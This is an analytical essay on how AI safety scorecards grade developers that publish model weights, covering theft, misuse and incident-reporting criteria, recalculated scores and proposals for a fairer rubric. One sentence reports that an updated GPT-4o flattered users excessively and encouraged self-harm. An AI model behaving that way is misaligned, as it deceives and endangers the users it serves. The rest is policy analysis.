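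Companies did much better on the White House commitments. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. Meta satisfied 20 of the 30 indicators, or 67%. Other companies that publish weights scored lower, including IBM (53%), Nvidia (50%) and Stability AI (37%).

In the 2023 review, Anthropic scored 82%, Google DeepMind and Microsoft 75%, OpenAI 74%, Amazon 58% and Meta 48%. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues write that Meta lost points mainly on securing model weights and on preventing and monitoring misuse.

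A company's position can change considerably depending on the evidence a scorecard uses. Stelling and colleagues put Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind, while AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that covers more than Frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Meta did better in SaferAI's grading partly because its Framework contained more detailed commitments to monitoring after release, even though it left better monitoring of open models to future research.

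### Marks for keeping weights secret

The criteria on theft fit open release worst. SaferAI calls the relevant safeguards containment measures, which it defines as "information security controls to prevent model theft or self-exfiltration". Self-exfiltration means that a model copies itself to a computer outside its developer's control. Scores for these measures ranged from 0% to 74%, and Meta received 10%. Amazon scored highest because its Framework described its security systems over nearly three pages and named its encryption standards.

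Meta received 75% on a separate criterion, which covers the level of security a company aims for. Meta said in its Framework that only a small number of experts would have access to a model at the critical risk level. It therefore described whom it would keep out much better than how it would keep them out. When Stelling and colleagues discuss the containment results, they do not mention that some of the companies publish weights.

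The White House study has three indicators for weight security. A company must keep the weights in a secure environment, have a programme to detect insider threats, and give access only to staff who need it. The commitment concerns "proprietary and unreleased" weights, so a developer that plans to publish a model can fulfil it until release. However, Wang and colleagues scored each company on its flagship model at the end of 2024. For Meta this was Llama 3.3, which anyone could already download.

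Meta, IBM, Nvidia and Stability AI all scored zero on weight security, and all had published the weights of the relevant models. None of the reasons given for their scores mentions that the weights were published. Meta had not described how it secured the weights of its Llama models, and had said it intended to detect insider threats but had not shown that it did. IBM and Nvidia sold security services to customers but did not clearly disclose that they used similar measures for their own models. The researchers found no relevant evidence for Stability AI.

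Microsoft scored 67%, although its flagship model in the study was Phi-4, whose weights it published on Hugging Face in January 2025. It earned the marks with a 2023 document that described security controls and access rules for its AI technology. A company that publishes weights could therefore score well on these indicators by describing its security in general terms.

The average score for weight security depends on how one treats Palantir, which, as far as Wang and colleagues knew, did not develop frontier models. In their abstract, they report an average of 17% and 11 companies with a score of zero. In their detailed tables, the average is 23% and only ten companies have zero. A different score for Palantir would account for the discrepancy. It has full marks by default in the tables, and a zero would lower the average to 17%. Without Palantir, the average would be 18%.

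The Index avoids the problem because it has no indicator for protecting weights from theft. The institute explains that companies rarely disclose what they spend on such protection.

### Marks for preventing misuse

SaferAI uses "deployment measures" to mean safeguards against misuse, such as training a model to refuse harmful requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and monitoring how people use it. Of these, only the refusal training stays with a downloaded copy. Scores for deployment measures ranged from 10% to 40%. Meta's Framework listed measures such as refusals and output monitoring, but did not specify which applied at each level of capability. Meta also scored 10% for the standard its safeguards had to meet, because it had promised to reduce risk to "moderate" levels without defining "moderate".

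Meta received 25%, the joint highest mark, on whether a company had shown that its safeguards were good enough. It had promised to stress-test them, but the graders pointed out that the promise covered only "models that are not being considered for external release". That would exclude any model Meta intended to publish. This is the closest Stelling and colleagues come to addressing open release in their discussion of deployment measures.

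One of the Index's indicators, "Protecting Safeguards from Fine-tuning", distinguishes between fine-tuning on a company's own platform, where the safety filters stay active, and the release of full weights. According to the grading sheet, users who have the full weights may be able to disable all protections "unless tamper-resistant controls are in place". The table shows the evidence reviewers had for this indicator and two others relevant to the Code.

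| Company | Safeguards against fine-tuning | Reporting serious incidents | The Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Weights of its best model protected. Earlier Llama models released with "no tamper-resistant safeguards" | Will update its safety report after a major incident. Shares some threat information with other companies | "Declined to sign" |
| Mistral | "Fully released weights of frontier models", with no tamper-resistant safeguards | "No information found" | "Signed" |
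| DeepSeek | The same as Mistral | Chinese law on reporting unlawful content and misuse | "No public stance" |
| Z.ai | The same as Mistral | The same as DeepSeek | "No public stance" |
| Alibaba | Weights of its best model protected. Other Qwen models released with no tamper-resistant safeguards | The same as DeepSeek | "No public stance" |

The sheet covers fine-tuning unevenly. It notes that older or smaller open-weight models from Meta, xAI and Alibaba lack tamper-resistant safeguards, but has no such remark about OpenAI's gpt-oss and Google's Gemma, which are also open-weight. It also omits OpenAI's filtering of the training data for gpt-oss and its tests of what an attacker could turn the model into, so a reviewer who had only this sheet could not have given OpenAI credit for either.

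Nobody can work out how much this indicator affected the grades. It is one of nine in the domain on current harms, where Z.ai, whose best model's weights are fully public, received a C-, and Meta, whose best model's weights are protected, received a D-. Reviewers held other things against Meta, including its record on children's safety. Publishing weights can also both help and hurt a company within this one grade, because the domain's privacy indicator counts letting people host a company's best model privately as evidence that the company respects its users' privacy. DeepSeek and Z.ai receive credit for this in the sheet.

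### Marks for incident reporting and for signing the Code

For incident reporting, reviewers checked whether a company had promised to notify governments, had a procedure for doing so and had published reports of past incidents. The sheet also summarises Commitment 9 of the Code, including its deadlines. A company can make a promise and write a procedure without logs, but building a record of published reports is harder without them. Anthropic and OpenAI had long lists of such reports, many about people whose accounts they had closed.

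However, developers that host their models do not always have a reporting policy. OpenAI told the institute in the survey that it had no written requirement to notify any external body.

The sheet lists Mistral as "No information found" under incident reporting and "Signed" under the Code, although a company that signs the Code commits to the reporting deadlines for any model with systemic risk. The Future of Life Institute treats the signature as a sign of readiness to meet the rules. But the indicator covers only whether a company has signed, so a Signatory that reported nothing would have the same entry as one that reported everything on time.

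For the three Chinese companies, the evidence on incidents comes from national law rather than company commitments. Chinese rules require providers to remove unlawful AI-generated content and report it to the authorities. According to the sheet, these rules are not directly about catastrophic risks.

### When a criterion does not fit open release

When a company cannot do what a criterion requires because it has published the weights, graders can give it zero, leave the criterion out, award the marks by default, or accept another measure that serves the same purpose.

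Wang and colleagues give full marks by default in some cases. The commitment on watermarks concerns audio and images, so companies whose flagship models produce only text received full marks for it. This is partly why watermarking had the highest average of the eight commitments, at 92%. Palantir's full marks for weight security in the tables follow the same rule. The researchers did not extend the rule to companies whose flagship models were already public. They argue that commitments should suit a company's role and give weight security as an example of a poor fit, but that example concerns companies that hardly develop models at all.

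Wang and colleagues were also reluctant to accept openness as a substitute for other measures. Meta claimed to have met the commitment on information sharing by publishing material about its models' capabilities and limitations. They gave credit for this under public reporting, but for information sharing they required more than was already public. Meta still scored 75%, mainly because it belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members exchange information about risks. In Stability AI's case, they agreed that publishing weights and documenting data helps others do better safety research, but gave the company no mark for advancing such research itself.

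SaferAI's scale has no "not applicable" rating. A company gets 0% if its Framework does not mention the subject of a criterion, whatever the reason. For some criteria, Stelling and colleagues accept another way of meeting the same goal. For example, a company that does not test its models rigorously itself can get full marks by having outsiders do it. In principle, they could also accept a safeguard for open weights, such as filtering training data, in place of usage monitoring, but their description of the method does not mention this.

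In the Index, tamper-resistant safeguards are the accepted substitute for keeping weights private. This condition is hard to meet because no published method of this kind has reliably survived determined attacks. A reviewer who thought an indicator unfair to open-weight developers could count it for less, but individual grades are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether anyone did. The institute gave reviewers an explanation of Chinese regulation so that they would not judge Chinese companies by Western assumptions about voluntary promises, but its methodology has no similar provision for companies that publish weights.

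In the guidance behind the 2023 review, the British government acknowledged that many methods of preventing misuse are "unavailable to frontier AI organisations releasing open-source models", and suggested that such developers could still try to enforce their licences. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues quote this passage to explain Meta's result, but their scale had only three marks, and the lowest meant "fails to meet best practice".

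## Whether low scores show weak safety or a rubric made for hosted models

Most of the marks that Meta and Mistral lose are for matters that publishing weights does not affect, such as who in the company is responsible for risk and how carefully it tests its models. Developers that publish weights also lose some marks on criteria that assume a hosted model. Meta loses a fraction of a percentage point this way in SaferAI's grading, but about seven points in the study of the White House commitments. Whether such a loss is unfair depends largely on how dangerous the published model is.

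### Which of the Code's duties survive publication

Five of the Code's ten commitments are the same for every developer, and the other five change at least in part depending on how a developer releases its models.

| Commitment | Effect of publishing weights | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Framework | None | The developer writes it before release and can review it without access to users. |
| 2. Identifying risks | None | The developer works from research, tests and imagined scenarios. |
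| 3. Analysing risks | Testing and outside evaluation continue. Monitoring takes another form. | Outsiders can test the weights, but the developer has no logs from other people's copies. |
| 4. Deciding whether risks are acceptable | None before release. Effective recall is lost afterwards. | Nobody can retrieve the copies. |
| 5. Safety mitigations | Safeguards in the weights remain, though users can attack them. Filtering by the developer is lost. | Whoever runs a copy chooses the software around it. |
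| 6. Security | Applies until publication, then ends | The weights are no longer secret. |
| 7. Model Report | None | The developer explains its own decision to the AI Office. |
| 8. Responsibilities | None | They concern the company's own board and staff. |
| 9. Incident reporting | Takes another form | News, research and outside reports have to replace logs. |
| 10. Documentation | None | The developer records its own work. |

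Commitment 6 is even narrower than the table suggests, because under the European Commission's text a developer need not protect a model from theft if it is less capable than one that anyone can already download. A grader who deducts marks for poorly protected weights may therefore be asking for more than the Code requires, even from a company that hosts all its models.

### SaferAI's scores without the hosting criteria

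SaferAI published the weight of every criterion and each company's score on it, so anyone can recalculate the totals. Each total is a weighted average:

S = Σwᵢsᵢ / Σwᵢ

Here sᵢ is the company's score on criterion i, and wᵢ is that criterion's weight. Removing a criterion means dropping its terms from both sums.

Two groups of criteria make sense only if the model weights are secret. A company's measures against theft count for 0.25 × 0.50 × 0.35 = 4.4% of the total score, and its security targets count for 0.25 × 0.65 × 0.30 × 0.35 = 1.7%. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 10% for its measures and 38% for its targets. Meta had described the targets in words but not in numbers. Together, these scores added 0.44 + 0.65 = 1.09 points to Meta's total.

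Meta's scores on the four dimensions average 21.25%. Without the criteria on theft, its total becomes

(21.25 − 1.09) / (1 − 0.061) = 21.5%.

The table repeats the calculation for Anthropic and xAI, which host their best models. The third row also leaves out the criteria on safeguards against misuse. The last row also leaves out those on checking that safeguards still work and searching for new kinds of risk after release.

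| Criteria removed | Share of total weight | Meta | Anthropic | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 21.3% | 34.3% | 16.0% |
| Theft | 6.1% | 21.5% | 34.1% | 16.8% |
| Theft and misuse | 12.2% | 21.6% | 33.8% | 16.5% |
| Theft, misuse and monitoring | 18.4% | 20.9% | 33.7% | 17.6% |

The changes are small, and the companies stay in the same order. Removing the most criteria lowers Meta's score, because it takes out Meta's 75% for plans to look for new risks after release, the highest mark of any company. The third row is also generous to Meta, since the misuse criteria it removes cover refusal training, which a developer can do without hosting the model. An appendix to the study lists totals about a point higher for Meta and Anthropic, but using them would hardly alter the changes.

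If graders instead gave Meta full marks by default on every criterion about theft or misuse, Meta would score 31%, still behind OpenAI at 33% and Anthropic at 34%.

Most of the 13-point gap between Meta and Anthropic comes from governance. Anthropic scored 49% on governance and Meta 15%, and governance counts for a quarter of the total, so it accounts for 34 / 4 = 8.5 points. Meta scored zero on the criteria for a board committee that oversees risk, an executive risk officer and an internal audit function. The Code's Measure 8.1 describes very similar arrangements as a way to comply with Commitment 8. Another 2.2 points come from the companies' plans for testing their models' capabilities. Anthropic had specified how often it would repeat its tests, while Meta had not. A company can set up these governance arrangements and schedule repeat tests whether or not it publishes weights.

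This calculation covers only Meta's 2025 Framework. It also cannot detect subtler bias, such as a grader judging a vague promise more leniently when it comes from a company that runs its own servers.

### A larger effect in the White House study

The choice of criteria mattered more in the study by Wang, Huang and colleagues. Meta satisfied none of the three indicators on weight security, and removing them raises its score from 67% (20/30) to 74% (20/27). IBM's score rises from 53% to 59%, and Nvidia's from 50% to 56%.

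OpenAI, which hosts its models, satisfied 25 of the 30 indicators, a score of 83%. Without the three indicators on weight security, its score would be 81% if it had satisfied all three and 93% if it had satisfied none. Meta would still be behind, but Wang and colleagues understated how well it had kept the commitments that made sense for a published model. The 2023 review for the British summit may have had a similar problem.

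### The case for calling the rubrics unfair

A developer that publishes weights can lose marks several times for the same decision. It may get separate low marks for failing to protect the weights, filter answers and log use. If graders consider publication dangerous, they could score it once and explain why. Readers could then see how much of a low total comes from the release and how much from careless testing or weak management.

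Publishing weights also has safety benefits that graders give little credit for. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, some research into how models work requires direct access to their parameters, and outside testers can attack published weights with the same tools that real attackers would use. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* cites DeepSeek R1, whose release let independent researchers study the safety of a model close to the frontier.

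Outside research on published weights has real benefits, but it does not replace control over a model. An outsider who finds a flaw cannot get every copy corrected, and may also help attackers who keep the old version. Much of the benefit goes to research on later models, so graders cannot easily count it toward the safety of the model they are assessing.

Defenders of open release also argue that graders should consider only the risk a release adds to what people can already do. This is known as marginal risk:

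marginal risk = risk with the release − risk without it

Under this approach, a developer would not lose marks for publishing a model that helps attackers no more than existing models or a search engine. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a high-level consensus that the risks of greater openness should be judged this way. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) likewise favors using marginal risk for dangers that existed before AI, such as cyberattacks. It adds that the increase should be an absolute number, because a 5% rise in heart attack deaths means far more deaths than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths.

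Gomes goes further and argues that restricting access to weights may move risk elsewhere, because people who cannot get a model openly may turn to unapproved tools or to suppliers in countries with less oversight. His evidence is mostly indirect. He cites a survey in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that employees were using prohibited public AI tools, and an American case involving at least $160 million of smuggled AI chips. These examples show that people evade restrictions, but not what would happen if a developer kept a dangerous model on its own servers, where nobody could obtain the weights without stealing them.

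### Why release is part of a developer's safety record

Whether to publish model weights is one of the most important safety decisions a developer makes. If a company gives up the ability to correct a dangerous model, its users and the public lose protection, even if the company had good reasons. Graders would miss this loss if they marked every criterion about control "not applicable".

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside testers then found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports that OpenAI restored an earlier version, which it could not have done for everyone using its open-weight gpt-oss-120b. The same paper says modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. The scorecards mainly cover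 other kinds of models, but image generators show that a developer's loss of control over its model can have serious consequences.

Z.ai, which itself publishes model weights, wrote the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* with Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety. They recommend treating an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a hosted one. The two organizations also report that Z.ai first gave vetted security partners access to GLM-5.3, then widened access, and published the full weights only after safety evaluations. A rubric that doesn't score how a model is released would give a developer no credit for such caution.

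Marginal risk also depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose criminals carry out 100 successful attacks a year without AI, and 140 with the models they can already download. A new release would raise the number to 150. Its marginal risk is 10 attacks if the baseline is today's models, but 50 if it is no AI. If four more developers then each release a model that adds 10 attacks, the total reaches 190, though each developer measures a marginal risk of only 10 against the models already available.

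*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls this a "boiling frog" dynamic, and OpenAI's researchers acknowledged the same problem when they compared gpt-oss with its rivals. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) opposes justifying an open-weight release by comparing it with the developer's previous one, which it calls "a slippery slope". *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* points out that if companies may count the risks they expect from competitors in the baseline, each can behave recklessly because it assumes the others will. Fixing the baseline at a particular year and limiting total risk would avoid most of these problems.

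SaferAI took a side in this dispute by adopting the criterion that a company should not judge its safeguards by how much risk its competitors accept. Stelling and colleagues criticised Meta for reserving its highest risk level for models that "uniquely enable" an attack. They also criticised OpenAI and Anthropic, two developers of hosted models, for reserving the right to take competitors' conduct into account. Someone who prefers marginal risk can reasonably reject this criterion, but it was not written only for hosted models.

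### How the answer depends on capability

Let H be the harm a model would add in a year if nobody restricted its use, and q the share of that harm that a host's controls would prevent. Publishing the weights instead of hosting the model gives up those controls, which adds H × q of harm a year.

The marks deducted for missing filters and logs should grow with the danger of the model. Suppose that a host could prevent 60% of the harm. If a weak model would contribute to one serious incident a year without a host's safeguards, publishing its weights instead of hosting it adds 0.6 incidents a year. If a much more capable model would contribute to 50, publishing its weights adds 30. A grader who gives zero for missing filters and logs would deduct the same number of marks in both cases. These numbers are invented, and nobody can yet estimate with much confidence how much harm a model would contribute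 to or what share of it a host could prevent.

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* cites evidence that the gap between what a model will do with its safeguards intact and what it can do without them widens as models grow. A developer of a large model therefore depends more on safeguards that others can remove. Z.ai and Concordia AI propose matching the scrutiny to the model's capability. A release more capable than the best hosted models would need the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continued monitoring, while one well below the frontier would need only lighter checks.

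The complaint that rubrics are unfair to open-weight models was thus most convincing when those models were far behind hosted ones. It is less convincing now that the British government's testers estimate the gap in cyberattack capability at four to seven months. A small gap does support the argument that the marginal risk of publishing weights is low, because attackers will soon have similar capabilities anyway. But comparing capabilities alone understates the risk that publication adds. A few months can give defenders time to repair the flaws that a new model can exploit, and the best hosted models have safeguards that published ones lack.

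### Mistral, Meta and xAI

Companies that host their best models do not consistently outrank those that publish them, as they should if publishing weights explained the low scores. In the Future of Life Institute's Index, Z.ai scored higher with an open-weight model than xAI did with a hosted one. Meta scored higher than xAI in both the Index and SaferAI's grading. Meta's Index score is weaker evidence because Meta was hosting its best model at the time, but the 2025 Framework that SaferAI graded dates from when Meta published its main models.

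Mistral failed on risk assessment and governance, areas where a developer can do the work before anyone downloads the model. Leaving out the current harms domain, which contains the indicator on fine-tuning, would raise Mistral's total from 0.33 to at most about 0.40. The total is the average of six domain scores, so they add up to about 1.98, and if Mistral scored zero on current harms, the average of the other five would be 1.98 / 5 = 0.40.

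The grades rule out publishing weights as the main explanation for the lowest totals. But nine companies are too few for a firm conclusion about developers that publish weights in general. Z.ai also failed on risk assessment and governance, so its lead over xAI is little evidence that it manages risk well. The grades don't show whether publishing weights is dangerous, since none of the scorecards adjusts its criteria to what a particular model can do.

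### Are graders measuring publicity?

Mistral may also have scored poorly because it did the required work but showed it only to the AI Office, which must receive the full Framework within five business days of its completion. Measure 10.2 requires public summaries only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks, and a company whose models all qualify as similarly safe or safer need not publish a summary of its Framework. A company could therefore comply with the Code and still receive an F from graders who cannot see its documents.

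This is a good objection to using the grades as evidence that a company has broken the rules. Stelling and colleagues respond that they chose practices they believe companies should document publicly. SaferAI's scores are therefore better evidence of whether outsiders can hold a company to account than of how safe its models are.

But whether a developer published its Framework does little to explain low scores in general. Meta published its Framework and still scored only 21%, so graders found much that was missing or vague in a document they could read. Mistral and Z.ai had voluntarily promised in 2024 to publish Frameworks and had not done so, which graders can fairly count against them whatever the Code requires.

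There is also reason to expect developers of open-weight models to publish more safety information. Once the weights are public, hosting companies and downstream modifiers control many of the remaining safeguards. They need to know which dangers the developer tested for, how easily the model's refusals can be removed and what a separate filter should block. The developer of a hosted model can act on most of this information itself. Publishing a summary is therefore more likely to be "necessary" to reduce risk under Measure 10.2 when the model is open-weight. The developer may leave out details that would help attackers.

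The largest companies may also have less choice about whether to publish. Stelling and colleagues note that California's SB-53 already requires large developers of frontier models to publish a Framework, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. As more companies publish, graders will be better able to distinguish companies that don't disclose their safety practices from those that have none to disclose.

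### How a fair rubric would work

A better rubric would start from the result a developer has to achieve and leave the method open. Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) propose something close to this in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*. Graders mainly judge whether a Framework, if followed, would keep risks at an acceptable level. They also consider whether the company is likely to follow it and whether outsiders can check. The rubric has seven criteria, graded from A to F, and none of them requires secret weights or logs.

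The Code already accepts this principle in places. One recital says that developers who achieve equal or better safety by more efficient means deserve recognition. Under Measure 6.2, a company may replace a listed security measure with another that achieves the same objective.

Graders could score the five unaffected commitments the same way for every company. For misuse, they could ask how much harm a skilled and well-funded attacker could do with what the developer has released. They would attack a hosted model through ordinary accounts, including any fine-tuning service, and would fine-tune an open-weight model directly and give it documents and tools. The limit on acceptable harm would be the same in both cases. The table applies three kinds of rubric to invented developers.

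| Developer | Marks for filters and logs | Criteria left out for open weights | Marks for results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosts a dangerous model with filters that work | High | High | High |
| Hosts a dangerous model with filters that often fail | Fairly high | Fairly high | Low |
| Publishes a model that adds little danger even after fine-tuning | Low | Not scored | High |
| Publishes a dangerous model that relies on refusals | Low | Not scored | Low |

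The two publishers differ only in their marks for results. Those marks also identify the host that has mostly not implemented the filters it describes, which a grader who read only its Framework could easily miss.

Monitoring is harder to score this way, but graders could run exercises. They might give a developer scattered public clues about ten invented incidents and record how many it connects to its model, and how quickly. A host could also use its logs. Graders would accept either method, but a publisher that found two incidents would still score lower than a host that found eight. The marks should count for more if the model is more dangerous.

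Alaga and colleagues acknowledge that graders would have to make many judgements and might give inconsistent scores. Their rubric weights all seven criteria equally, although these are unlikely to be equally important, and it doesn't specify which commitments companies should make. Checklists are easier to apply and give clearer advice, which helps to explain why graders use them. Several experts could reduce the disagreement by grading separately, discussing their reasons and then revising their grades. Alaga and colleagues also suggest audits by outsiders with access to confidential documents and key staff, which would largely answer the objection about publicity.

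Public weights make results easier to test in one respect, because graders can remove the model's refusals themselves and measure what it can do. To test a hosted model without its filters, graders need the developer to give them access. Signatories to the Code must give some outside evaluators this access and may not retaliate against those who follow the rules, but they set the criteria for choosing the evaluators.
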